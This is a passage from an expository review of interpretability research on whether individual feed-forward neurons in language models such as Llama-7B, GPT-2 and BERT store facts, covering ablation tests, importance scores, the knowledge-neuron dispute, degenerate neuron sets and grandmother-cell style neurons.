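Neurons chosen by length or activation are chosen without regard to the answer, and removing them barely lowered its probability. Removing the ten most active neurons even raised the answer's average probability slightly, presumably because many of them support other tokens.

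Choosing neurons by the answer's rank in their token lists tests readability most directly, because the rank depends only on the weights. This method picks the same ten neurons for every prompt with the same answer. Llama-7B has about 352,000 feed-forward neurons and 32,000 tokens, so an average token tops the lists of about eleven neurons. The ten neurons chosen for an answer therefore mostly have it at or near the top. Removing them caused a drop of only 3.4 percentage points, compared with 12.3 for the ten neurons with the highest importance scores. This is probably because many of the well-labelled neurons hardly fire on the prompt.

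Weighting the rank by activation brings the loss to 8.5 points. The measure is still crude because a neuron with the answer in second place gets half the credit of one with the answer in first place, however small the difference between the two. It also ignores the sign of the activation, which can be negative in Llama-7B as in Qwen3. In GPT2-large, where activations never go far below zero, the weighted rank achieved 84 percent of the importance score's effect, compared with 69 percent in Llama-7B, but the two models differ in many other ways.

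The probability that a neuron's output alone assigns to the target is a graded measure of readability that accounts for both sign and strength. Choosing neurons by this measure did 10.7 points of damage to Llama-7B, or 87 percent of the damage from choosing them by the importance score (66 percent on the log scale). So a neuron's top tokens predict the damage fairly well when combined with how strongly and in which direction it fires, but that combination is nearly a measure of the neuron's direct effect. Readability seems to be useful mainly as a stand-in for that effect, and a poor one by itself.

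Using the logarithm also changes which neurons rank highest. Yu and Ananiadou moved in 60 equal steps from the vector at the start of the model to the one at the end, and computed the answer's probability at each step. The log probability rose in a nearly straight line over the first 40 steps, whereas the plain probability rose mostly over the last 20. Ranking by plain probability therefore favours layers 23 to 31, while ranking by log probability also finds neurons from layer 17 onwards.

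The importance score had an advantage in the comparison it won, because it estimates the same quantity that the test measures. Yu and Ananiadou list as a limitation that they didn't compare the score with methods that use gradients or remove neurons one by one. They also didn't match readable neurons with equally important unreadable ones, so the results don't show whether readability adds anything at a given level of importance.

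### Hundreds of neurons, readable and unreadable

In a larger test, Yu and Ananiadou removed 300 value neurons for each prompt: 100 feed-forward neurons and 200 similar units inside attention heads. The answer's probability fell by more than 99 percent in both models. Removing 300 random neurons lowered it by 0.14 percent.

The importance scores help explain how so few neurons can be decisive. In Llama-7B, the positive scores of all feed-forward neurons add up to between 69 and 91, depending on the type of question. The top 100 contribute 5.5 to 7.0, or 7 to 10 percent. Neurons that push the answer down cancel nearly all the rest, leaving a net total of only 2.5 to 6.5. Removing the top 100 takes away about as much as that net total, so the answer can depend on them even though other neurons supply most of the upward push.

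Most of the value neurons that Yu and Ananiadou projected had top tokens related to the answer, often because they belonged to the same category. One neuron in GPT2-large, for example, has Chile, Nicaragua, Finland, Ireland and Belarus among its top tokens. Some value neurons also recur across questions. In Llama-7B, 21 neurons were in the top 300 for more than half of the country questions, and 95 were for more than half of the month questions. Neurons like these can't be what links a particular question to its answer.

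They then removed 1,000 query neurons from shallow layers, and the answer's probability fell by 95 percent in both models, compared with 1.1 percent for 1,000 random neurons. They found few query neurons whose top tokens had any readable connection to the answer. One in the first layer of GPT2-large has "Lion", "Bull", "Liver" and "riot" among its top tokens.

A 95 percent loss leaves several times as much of the original probability as a 99 percent loss. The query group was also more than three times as large. Still, the result is strong evidence that unreadable neurons can matter a great deal.

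One might suspect that these neurons are simply active on everything, so that removing them damages the model in general. Random neurons are a weak control here too, but if the query neurons were always the same, they would recur across prompts, and in Llama-7B they mostly don't. For languages, capitals and countries, only one neuron per type was in the top 300 query neurons on more than half the prompts. (For numbers and months there were 39 and 44, so general damage is a more serious possibility there.)

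### Three plus five

Yu and Ananiadou (2024) applied the importance score to one-digit sums in Llama-7B. They think the model memorises sums like 3+5=8, which would make the task similar to factual recall. They had first zeroed each of the model's 1,024 attention heads in turn on two-digit problems. Zeroing most heads made little difference, but zeroing head 22 in layer 17 reduced accuracy on addition from 96.8 to 42.9 percent.

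To find out what that head does, they computed every neuron's importance for "3+5=" with the head on and off, then ranked the neurons by how much importance they lost when it was off. The top three all had words or numerals for eight among their top tokens. The activation of the first, in layer 28, fell from 6.21 to 0.95 when the head was turned off. In this case, the readable neurons were downstream of the head, which determined whether they fired.

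They then repeated the ranking for every one-digit addition and subtraction problem. In one test they removed the highest-ranked neurons, and in another they kept only those and removed every other feed-forward neuron in layers 17 to 31.

| Size of the top group | Accuracy lost by removing the group | Accuracy lost by removing all the others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68.4% | 38.2% |
| 20 | 86.8% | 18.4% |
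| 30 | 89.5% | 13.2% |
| 50 | 96.0% | 7.8% |
| 99 | 100% | 3.9% |

Those fifteen layers have 165,120 neurons, so the second test with 99 neurons removes 165,021 and barely reduces accuracy. The percentages all fit a set of 76 problems, in which case 3.9 percent is three wrong answers. This is perhaps the most striking result for sparse neurons in either paper, because it tests whether the group is both necessary and sufficient.

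However, like the 27 neurons, these were chosen using the correct answer. For "3+5=", removing the rest also removes the late neurons that support "7" and "9", leaving neurons that favour "8". A useful comparison would be to keep the 99 neurons that most favour "7" instead. If the model then answered "7", this would show that the choice of which late neurons to keep can determine the model's answer. It would also be useful to remove all 165,120 neurons, to see how often attention and the first 17 layers produce the right digit by themselves.

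The neurons also affect one another. When Yu and Ananiadou removed only the lowest-layer neuron from each group of 99, the group's activations fell by 15.8 percent. Some of the readable neurons are therefore query neurons for the others.

In a later experiment in the same paper, Yu and Ananiadou used one fixed set of neurons. They pooled the top 500 neurons for every one-digit problem, which came to 5 percent of the neurons in layers 17 to 31, and deleted the rest. They then fine-tuned a small number of added weights in layer 9. This model solved 82.3 percent of two-digit problems, compared with 89.3 percent for a fine-tuned model with all its neurons and 17.1 percent for one with a random 5 percent. The chosen neurons are therefore useful beyond the problems used to choose them. But the fixed set has about 8,000 neurons, whereas 99 were enough when they could be chosen separately for each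 problem, and the fine-tuning may have adapted the model to the remaining neurons.

The arithmetic study also found that some neurons with unreadable top tokens become readable once attention is taken into account. The top tokens of one neuron in layer 12 include "rd", "quarters" and "Constraint". Yu and Ananiadou multiplied its output weights by the matrices that an attention layer applies when it moves information between positions, then projected the result onto the vocabulary. The top tokens became "III", "three", "3" and "triple". When the researchers removed 1,953 shallow neurons that became readable in this way, accuracy fell by 53.9 percent, compared with 2.6 percent for the same number of random shallow neurons. The usual projection captures only direct effects, so a neuron whose output goes through attention first may look unreadable even if its effect is interpretable.

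### Readable units in image and inference networks

Researchers asked a similar question about image networks some years earlier. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether units that respond to one class of image matter more than units that respond to many. For each unit they computed

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

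where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ its average on all the others. A unit that averages 0.9 on ships and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8.

They then zeroed units one at a time and measured how much the network's error grew. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity was almost unrelated to the increase in error, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In a network that classifies small photographs (CIFAR-10), the correlation was −0.428, so zeroing more selective units tended to increase the error less. Early layers produced nearly all of that negative relationship, and later layers showed none. DeepMind (2018), where the four researchers worked, described this as evidence that individual neurons may be much less important than they first appear.

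This result has limited implications for "basketball" neurons, for two reasons. Selectivity describes which inputs activate a unit, whereas vocabulary projection describes which tokens its output promotes, and a neuron can be specific in one way but not the other. The test also averaged the damage over all classes, so a unit that responds only to ships can matter mainly for a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images and still look unimportant. The factual tests avoid that problem by measuring one answer at a time. Morcos and colleagues warn that they measured selectivity for whole classes and that the result may not hold for narrower features.

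A model can't work out Tim Duncan's sport from general rules and has to memorise it, so another result in their paper is relevant. They trained some networks on randomly shuffled labels, which can only be memorised. As units were removed in random order, these networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the true labels. They expected this because they thought memorising would use more of a network's capacity, making a random unit more likely to be in use. The result fits better with memorised material being spread across many units than with it being held in a few.

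Removing one unit at a time can also miss a property that several units share. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) therefore varied how selective the units were during training and measured the effect on performance. *Position* (2026) uses that result as a cautionary tale about neurons that respond to a single class, which turned out to be a side effect of training that harmed performance, although they had looked like a promising route to interpretability.

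Whether more interpretable neurons go with higher or lower accuracy may depend on the task. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, described each neuron with a logical formula, such as "water or river, and not blue", and scored how well the formula matched the inputs that activated the neuron. This score correlated positively with accuracy on those inputs in a scene-recognition network (0.31), but negatively in a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another (−0.60).

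This happens because simple formulas suit one task and not the other. Recognising a bathroom depends on spotting things like sinks. But a neuron in the sentence network that fires when "man" appears in the first sentence but not the second implements a shortcut, and shortcuts often give wrong answers. Mu and Andreas conclude that whether readable neurons correlate with good performance depends on the concepts used to read them. They measured accuracy when a neuron was active but didn't remove it, so the correlations don't show that any neuron caused the right or wrong answers.

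Tokens are probably the right concepts for the last step of factual recall, since that step produces a token. There is less reason to expect a neuron's function in earlier steps to match a list of words.

### Neurons that affect every answer

Some neurons matter a lot without favouring any answer. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies two kinds in the last layer of several models. The first, entropy neurons, have unusually large output weights but barely change the differences between token scores. Training usually keeps weights small unless they are useful, so these neurons are presumably useful.

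Entropy neurons work through the rescaling that real models apply to the final vector. They write almost entirely along a few directions in the residual stream that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions are like this. The neurons' output makes the final vector longer. The model then divides the vector by a measure of its length, which shrinks every token's score towards the average.

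Suppose "basketball" scores 4 and the two other candidates score 1 each, which gives "basketball" a probability of 0.91. If an entropy neuron doubles the divisor, the scores become 2, 0.5 and 0.5, and the probability of "basketball" drops to 0.69, but it still ranks first.

To confirm the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues set neurons to their average activation, once while letting the divisor change and once while holding it fixed. Holding it fixed made no significant difference for 100 random neurons but a large one for six entropy neurons. In some cases, the direct effect on the scores was only a small fraction of the total. One of the six seems to lower GPT-2 Small's confidence when the model repeats earlier text. Capping that neuron's activation at its average reduced the entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) by up to 70 percent.

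The second kind, token frequency neurons, shift the model's whole output distribution towards or away from the frequencies of tokens in ordinary text. One in Pythia-410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. Its top tokens would presumably be a mix of rare tokens unrelated to any question.

Vocabulary projection can't identify the role of either kind. An importance score that leaves out the rescaling will also miss entropy neurons. The result of an ablation depends on how the experimenter measures the damage. An entropy neuron looks irrelevant if the experimenter records only the model's top answer, but removing it changes the accuracy if the experimenter samples answers, as in the 27-neuron test. If the model was confidently right, accuracy should go up. Removing a control group of unreadable neurons could therefore look harmless if the group happened to include entropy neurons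 that were lowering the correct answer's probability.

### Sorting enough neurons by effect

All of these tests rank a very large number of neurons and then study the top of the list. For example, *do we need sparsity afterall*, a post reporting an exploratory project of about 20 hours, ranked 239,616 neurons in the model Gemma-2-2B by the product of two numbers: how much a neuron's activation differs between two similar prompts, and how sensitive the answer's score is to that activation. Changing the top 100 neurons shifted the score by 11.06, while changing random neurons shifted it by 0.05. A commenter replied that this was unsurprising because, even if the neurons were random, sorting them by effect would turn up a small set with a large effect.

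A rough calculation shows how strong this objection is. Suppose Llama-7B had no specialised neurons, and each of its 352,256 feed-forward neurons pushed the answer up or down by a random amount from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The 100 largest upward pushes would add up to about 370, while the pushes of 100 random neurons would typically add up to about 10 in either direction. Selection alone would make the top group's total nearly 40 times as large.

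So a large gap between top and random neurons is weak evidence of specialisation. But the same calculation also counts against the objection in its simplest form, because the real contributions are far more concentrated than a bell curve would make them. The top 100 neurons supply about 0.3 percent of the total upward push in the imaginary model and 7 to 10 percent in the real Llama-7B, roughly 30 times as much. That still doesn't mean the top neurons are specialised for a particular fact. In a trained network, many neurons are almost inactive on a given prompt and a few write very strongly, which would make contributions unequal whatever the neurons were for.

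Statisticians call a version of this problem circular analysis, which *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes as using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. When a researcher scans many components and reports the best, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) recommends a standard correction, which is to divide the significance threshold by the number scanned. For 352,256 neurons, the usual threshold of 0.05 would become about 0.00000014.

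A stricter threshold helps when noise could make a useless neuron look useful. But ablation on a single prompt has no such noise. If removing 100 neurons destroys the answer once, it will do so every time. Generalizing from that prompt to what the neurons are for is doubtful, and a stricter threshold doesn't make it any safer.

A better comparison is with a network that can't contain the mechanism in question. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because they had tested thousands of regions without correcting for the number of tests. Similarly, a simple classifier trained on the activations of a language model with random weights can predict whether a film review is positive with better than chance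 accuracy. The paper recommends running the same analysis on the trained network and on randomised or partly trained versions of it. For a factual test, one could rank neurons by their effect on a randomised model's top token, remove the 27 with the largest effect, and measure how far that token falls. If it fell about as far as "basketball" did, the size of the drop would be weak evidence about learned facts.

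The Gemma post gave a different reply, that the top neurons were also easier to interpret. Their strongest activations were 7.95 standard deviations from their usual level, compared with 4.13 for an average neuron. But some of this difference follows from the ranking, because a neuron with a sharp peak will often show a large difference between two prompts, which is half of the formula that selected it.

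The most direct answer is to choose the neurons on one prompt and test them on others. Yavuz does this with twelve neurons per question, six with the largest measured effects and six more with the largest estimated effects, and never uses rephrasings or other questions to choose them. Ranking methods have also improved. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use gradients to find about 100 neurons that are enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject.

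### Two rankings of the same neurons

If a few neurons were clearly responsible for an answer, different methods of finding them should agree. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues tested this in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (October 2026), using five recent models from the Qwen and Gemma families. Each prompt contained a website's name and its IP address (the number that identifies it on the internet), and the model had to copy one of them. Because the answer is in the prompt, the task doesn't test stored facts. The paper's "neurons" are also single dimensions of an attention head's output, so the study is only indirect evidence about feed-forward neurons.

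They first found a few attention heads that the task depended on, between one and nine per model. They then ranked the dimensions of these heads in two ways. For the causal ranking, they zeroed each dimension and measured the drop in the log probability of the right answer. For the correlational ranking, they measured how well each dimension's activation distinguished the task's prompts from ordinary questions such as "What is 67 + 14?"

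The two rankings put the same dimension first only in Qwen3.5-4B. In three other models, the top dimensions differed but belonged to the same head, and in Qwen3.5-9B they belonged to different heads. We should expect some disagreement because the rankings measure different things. Many dimensions could differ between a request for an IP address and a sum without helping to copy the address. Several may also carry overlapping versions of the same signal, as Kadir and colleagues suggest, in which case small differences determine which ranks first.

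They also trained simple detectors to recognise retrieval prompts, using either the top causal dimension or the whole selected heads. A detector's score is the chance that it rates a random retrieval prompt above a random prompt of another kind, so guessing would score 0.5. On prompts like those used to find the heads, the whole-head detectors scored 1.000 in every model. The single-dimension detectors scored at least 0.969 in four models but only 0.665 in Qwen3-8B, no better than with a randomly chosen dimension.

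On internet records from another source, the whole-head detectors still scored at least 0.971. The single-dimension detectors fell to between 0.285 and 0.866, and three of the five did worse than guessing. The single-dimension detector for Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.535, although it had previously been perfect and both rankings had chosen the same dimension. Two rankings can therefore agree on a dimension for the original prompts without that dimension carrying the same signal on new ones.

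## Knowledge neurons in BERT and the dispute over them

A neuron that matters on one prompt may not matter on another. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, tried to deal with this by keeping only neurons that mattered across several wordings of the same question. They found about four per fact in the language model BERT and called them knowledge neurons. Many later claims that a few neurons carry a fact go back to this paper, which relied on a description of feed-forward layers from a few months earlier.

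### Keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues pointed out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) that a feed-forward layer has almost the same formula as a kind of lookup memory. A neuron's input weights act as a key, and its output weights act as the value stored under that key. Because the layer adds up the outputs of all its neurons, it returns a blend of entries rather than a single one.

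To see what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They collected the 25 text fragments that activated each neuron most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. A neuron in the first layer responded to fragments ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to fragments about television shows.

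The values matched the keys less often. In the upper layers, up to 3.5 percent of neurons most strongly promoted the token that actually followed the text fragment that activated them most. The rate expected by chance is 0.0004 percent, so the match is real but uncommon.

The same paper has evidence against the idea that one entry holds one fact. A typical fragment activated 10 to 50 percent of a layer's 4,096 neurons. In at least 68 percent of cases, the layer's top token was not the top token of any neuron in it. When a neuron's top token did match the layer's, it was usually a very common word such as "the" or "of". Researchers still use the key-value formula, for example in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

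### About four neurons per fact

Dai and colleagues used the memory analogy to ask which entries express a given fact. They studied BERT, which has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in all. BERT fills in blanks, as in "The capital of Ireland is ___", and can use the words on both sides. They examined neurons only at the blank, which corresponds to the last position of the Duncan prompt.

They scored each neuron with integrated gradients. Let $\bar m$ be the neuron's normal activation and $P(m)$ the probability of the right answer when the experimenter sets the activation to $m$. The score is

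$$\text{Attr} = \bar m \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar m)}{\partial m}\, d\alpha$$

The gradient is the rate at which the probability changes as the activation changes. Measuring it only at the normal activation would understate a neuron's contribution when the answer is already likely. In the earlier example, a neuron with an activation of 2 raises the probability of "basketball" from 0.58 to 0.91, a contribution of 0.33. Multiplying the activation by the gradient at that point gives only 0.16, because the probability rises more slowly as it approaches 1. Multiplying the activation by the average gradient from 0 to 2 gives the correct 0.33.

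For a single neuron, the integral equals $P(\bar m) - P(0)$, the drop in $P$ from setting it to zero. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps, which took 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts. That is far too little time to treat 36,864 neurons separately, so they presumably varied many neurons together and used the gradients to divide up the effect. Either way, the score estimates much the same effect that they later tested. Unlike Yu and Ananiadou's importance score, it includes a neuron's effect through later layers.

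Dai and colleagues then filtered the neurons. They reasoned that different wordings of a fact should share the neurons that express it, but not those that respond to particular words or grammar. For each prompt, they kept the neurons whose score was at least 20 percent of the highest. From these, they selected the neurons kept for more than 70 percent of a fact's prompts, and adjusted this cut-off in steps of 5 percentage points until each relation (such as "capital of") averaged two to five neurons per fact.

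The final average was 4.13 neurons per fact, but this number depends largely on the chosen cut-off, and a looser one would have given more neurons. The procedure didn't fix how much the sets of neurons overlap. Two facts shared 1.23 neurons on average if they had the same relation and 0.09 if they had different relations.

Knowledge neurons can't all be exclusive to one fact. The dataset, ParaRel, has 27,738 facts. At 4.13 neurons per fact, that makes about 114,600 assignments among BERT's 36,864 neurons, so an average neuron would have to serve about three facts. In practice the sharing must be greater, because most of the neurons Dai and colleagues found were in the top few layers.

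### Suppressing, amplifying and rewriting

Dai and colleagues found that setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 29.03 percent, while doubling their activations raised it by 31.17 percent. When they did the same to neurons chosen only for high activation, the probability fell by 1.47 and 1.27 percent, respectively.

They also tried to erase whole relations. For each of four relations, they took the 20 neurons that appeared most often among the knowledge neurons for its facts and set their output weights to zero. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is one divided by the typical probability of the right answer, so higher is worse.

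| Erased relation | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Rise on other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | 1.1% |
| Citizenship | 28 | 38.3 | 4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | 4.3% |
| Place of work | 58 | 140 | 10.1% |

The damage was mostly to the intended relation, which is good evidence that these neurons are specific to a relation, but not that they are specific to a fact. BERT also had little knowledge to erase in two of the four cases, since a perplexity of 1,450 means that it typically gave the right birthplace a probability of about 0.07 percent.

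To change a single fact, Dai and colleagues subtracted the old answer's word vector from the output weights of the fact's knowledge neurons and added eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer became BERT's top choice in 34.4 percent of cases, compared with none when they edited the same number of random neurons. But as with ACE, a successful edit doesn't show that the neurons held the old answer, because adding a large multiple of a word's vector to a neuron's output weights makes the neuron promote that word whenever it fires.

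Perhaps the best evidence in the paper comes from text that wasn't used to choose the neurons. Dai and colleagues collected web pages mentioning both Ireland and Dublin, and blanked out "Dublin". The neurons for Ireland's capital had an average activation of 6.36 on a sentence calling Dublin "the capital and largest city of Ireland", but only 1.27 on one calling it an iconic destination. Neurons that only promoted the word "Dublin" might have been active on both. These neurons seem to respond to the relation as well, but the example doesn't show whether they would also fire for Paris and France.

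### Early objections

The forum post *knowledge neurons in pretrained transformers*, which has the same title as the paper, first credited Dai and colleagues with showing that specific neurons in BERT store facts. After reading a sceptical reply, its writer added an edit beginning "Maybe not".

One objection was that the answer keeps most of its probability when the neurons are zeroed. For example, a 29 percent fall would take an answer from 0.80 to 0.57, still more than all its rivals combined. If BERT held the fact only in these neurons, zeroing them should have left the answer about as likely as any other capital. Finding part of the location would still be progress, but the fall doesn't show that the neurons hold 29 percent of the fact. They may only help produce the word in the final step.

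Another objection concerned the harm that erasing neurons did to other facts. Removing the 20 place-of-work neurons, about one in 1,800 of BERT's neurons, raised perplexity on other relations by 10.1 percent. Training with dropout randomly switches off a share of a network's activations, so a model trained that way should tolerate losing many. If every group of 20 did as much harm as the place-of-work neurons, losing a tenth of all neurons would multiply BERT's perplexity by tens of millions. Even with the 1.1 percent rise found for place of birth, the same loss would multiply perplexity by about seven. So the chosen neurons probably matter to unrelated relations much more than typical neurons do. Erasing 20 random neurons would have been a useful control, but Dai and colleagues didn't include one in the erasure test.

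Critics also doubted that training would dedicate neurons to individual facts, because doing so wastes space. Later work supports this objection. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, cites an estimate that a fully trained transformer can store about 2 bits of knowledge per weight. At that rate, a BERT neuron's 1,536 weights could store about 3,000 bits, while choosing one answer from 1,000 takes only about 10. BERT may be well below capacity, but a model near that limit couldn't reserve four neurons for each fact.

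### The method finds grammar too

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same procedure to grammar. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", and searched BERT for neurons that support the correct word.

They found one neuron for the singular and one for the plural. The search identified the plural neuron for every combination of a noun with "these" or "those", and never for "this" or "that". Zeroing it made most singular words more likely and plural words less likely, including "two", "both" and "several", which were not used in the search. By Dai and colleagues' measures, grammar was about as localised as facts were, and its neurons were in the same upper layers.

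However, the neuron's effect didn't exactly match the grammatical rule. Zeroing it also made "scattered" less likely. "Scattered rioting" is correct English, but "scattered" occurs more often with plural nouns. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together.

Editing these neurons also rarely changed BERT's choice. Before the edit, BERT preferred the correct word in 97.1 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the sentence type. The edit lowered this by 2.0 to 5.2 percentage points. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which the knowledge-neuron method made the model give the requested answer in 1.66 to 47.86 percent of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

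They then tested ROME, a later editing method that rewrites a feed-forward layer's weights. It almost always changed the answer to the edited question, but often not the answers to closely related questions. After an edit making Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After an edit making a lawyer the person to see about a toothache, the model's answer for "tooth pain" was still a dentist. Across their datasets, edits carried over to synonyms in 52 to 58 percent of cases and to reversed questions in 24 to 34 percent.

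### Whether this is knowledge

Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. They argue that knowing a fact involves more than producing a word after a particular phrase. Someone who knows that Ottawa is Canada's capital can also say which country has Ottawa as its capital, and still knows the fact when a synonym replaces one of the words. The effects of the edits did not carry over to reversed questions or to synonyms. Niu and colleagues think the rest of the model determines the final output, so researchers should study whole circuits, including attention. *The AI Hippocampus* describes later work that does this by removing connections between components to find the "knowledge circuits" behind a fact.

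A defender of knowledge neurons could reply that the method's findings about facts may still be correct, even though the grammar result shows that the method isn't specific to facts. BERT also had to learn which words are plural, and might well store that information in a neuron.

The low rate of changed choices is also weaker evidence than it looks, because probabilities can shift a lot without changing the choice. If BERT gives "those" a probability of 0.98 and "that" 0.01, halving the first and doubling the second still leaves "those" far ahead. Two to five neurons may also have been too few, since Yu and Ananiadou found much more damage when they removed 300 value neurons per prompt.

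The failures on reversed questions are also compatible with storage, though of an inflexible kind. A model could store "Canada's capital is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" separately, in which case editing the first would leave the second unchanged.

These replies weaken the strong claim that feed-forward neurons store nothing worth calling knowledge, but they give less support to the original thesis that a few neurons store each fact. A neuron for plurals applies to thousands of nouns rather than to one fact, and if 300 neurons are needed to remove an answer, then four neurons didn't store it. Part of the dispute is only about how strictly to define "knowledge", which ablation can't settle.

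### Several sets for one fact

An answer may also survive because different neurons can carry the same fact and the model needs only some of them. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) proposed this in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* and called such neurons degenerate, a term from biology. For example, if removing neurons 1 and 2 has little effect, and so does removing 3, 4 and 5, but removing all five destroys the answer, then each group can replace the other. Each group may also carry other facts, so the two aren't simply spare copies.

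Checking every subset of $n$ neurons takes about $2^n$ tests, so Chen and colleagues searched only for pairs of neurons that made little difference individually but a large difference together. They reported such pairs in several models, including BERT and GPT-2.

In a follow-up, *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024), the team allowed larger groups, which they found by clustering strongly connected neurons. In GPT-2, removing some but not all of a fact's groups lowered the answer's probability by 9.32 percent on average, while removing all of them lowered it by 55.60 percent. With the pairs found by the earlier method, removing one neuron raised the probability by 0.8 percent, and removing both lowered it by only 0.9 percent.

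The larger groups are better evidence, but the pattern can occur without separate copies of a fact. Suppose "basketball" leads its only serious rival by 6 points, and two groups of neurons each contribute 4 points to that lead.

| Groups removed | Lead of "basketball" | Probability of "basketball" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0.998 |
| Either one | 2 | 0.88 |
| Both | −2 | 0.12 |

Removing one group lowers the correct answer's probability by 12 percent and removing both lowers it by 88 percent, even though the groups' contributions to the margin add up and neither group compensates for the other. Each group might only raise the scores of sports words. Chen and colleagues report changes in probability, which can't distinguish this case from one where the second group becomes more active after the first is removed. Changes in the margin could, because each removal would lower it by 4 points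 in this case, while removing the first group would lower it by less than 4 if the second became more active.

In both cases, a set of neurons may be sufficient for an answer even if the model still gives that answer after the set is removed. Nor does losing the answer show that the set was the only sufficient one. In newer models, Yavuz has since found sufficient sets that share no neurons. This degeneracy, in which different sets can produce the same answer, helps explain why removing Dai and colleagues' neurons left 71 percent of the correct answer's probability. But it also weakens their thesis, because a fact with several sufficient sets isn't located in just one group of about four neurons.

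### New wordings and newer models

The original method filters neurons on the assumption that different wordings of a fact share them. Chen, Cao and colleagues tested that assumption in GPT-2, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B in *Knowledge Localization* (2024, revised 2025). They identified the knowledge neurons for each wording separately, then computed the fraction of all these neurons that appeared for more than one wording. For example, if three wordings gave the sets {a, b}, {b, c} and {d, e}, the score would be 0.2, because only one of the five neurons recurs.

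Most facts in Llama-3-8B scored far lower. Three methods of finding the neurons all classed 77 percent of facts as inconsistent, with average scores of about 0.03. The share was 42 percent for GPT-2 and 55 percent for Llama-2-7B. These shares depend on the cut-off, and a second one gave 53 percent for GPT-2 and 70 percent for both Llama models. All three methods are versions of integrated gradients, so they could share the same errors.

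An erasure test supports the finding, though. When Chen and colleagues zeroed the neurons for one wording of an inconsistent fact in Llama-3-8B, the erasure hardly carried over to other wordings, with a score of 0.04 out of 1. Zeroing the neurons for all the wordings raised this to 0.40, but the score for preserving answers to unrelated questions fell from 0.90 to 0.50, and the model's perplexity on ordinary text roughly doubled. They conclude that the neurons are tied to the question more than to the fact, and that attention selects which ones to use. For these facts, there was no small set of neurons whose removal would delete the fact and little else.

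Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, ran the attribution method on 20 factual prompts in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. Eight neurons were among the 20 highest-scoring on at least 16 of the prompts, even though the answers ranged from "Paris" to "Jupiter". Three of the eight (numbers 1611, 2044 and 2910) are also on Niu and colleagues' list for masculine pronouns in the same model. Neurons that are identified for capitals, planets and pronouns can't be what stores any one of them.

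Zeroing the top 20 neurons for a prompt raised the answer's probability by an average of 8.0 percentage points. According to Balogh, these neurons push the model towards words like "the", and removing them lets the answer supplied by attention come through. The rise is still odd, because a high positive score should mean that a neuron helps the answer. Perhaps the ranking ignored the sign of the scores, or the neurons have a different effect when removed together. The test also covers only one layer of one small model. Balogh leaves open whether BERT's knowledge neurons work the same way. Dai and colleagues found that different relations share few of those neurons, which suggests that they may not.

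The broader idea that feed-forward layers store facts has held up better than the count of four neurons. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) still cites this line of research, from Geva and colleagues through knowledge neurons to later editing methods, as strong evidence for it. The location of the relevant neurons is less settled. Dai and colleagues searched only at the blank, so they could not have found neurons that act at the word "Ireland". *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* reports neurons for particular people and places, mostly in the early layers.

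## Single neurons that recognise a person or place

Dai and colleagues looked for neurons at the blank, where BERT produces its answer. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (April 2026), Yona, Barzilay and colleagues looked for them at the name of the person or place. They asked whether a model has a neuron that fires for one person or place whatever the question, and whether the model can recall anything about that person or place without it.

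The title refers to the grandmother-cell hypothesis, an old idea in neuroscience that the brain has a single neuron for each familiar person or thing. The neuron for one's grandmother would fire whenever one saw her, heard her or read her name, and would not fire for anyone else.

Jerry Lettvin, who coined the term "grandmother cell", introduced the idea with a story about a surgeon. As Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* retells it, the surgeon removes several thousand neurons related to a patient's mother, and the patient wakes up with no memory of her. Yona and colleagues looked for the same pattern in language models, where a model would lose everything about one subject and little else.

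### Finding the neurons

The researchers chose 200 popular subjects from PopQA, a set of factual questions based on Wikidata. The subjects were 48 people, 82 places, 6 organisations and 64 others, many of them films. For each subject they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every feed-forward neuron's activation at the last token of the name. If the name had come first, every prompt about a subject would have given the same activations.

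They then measured how far each activation was from the neuron's average on 399 generic prompts, in standard deviations. Calling this number $z$, and leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

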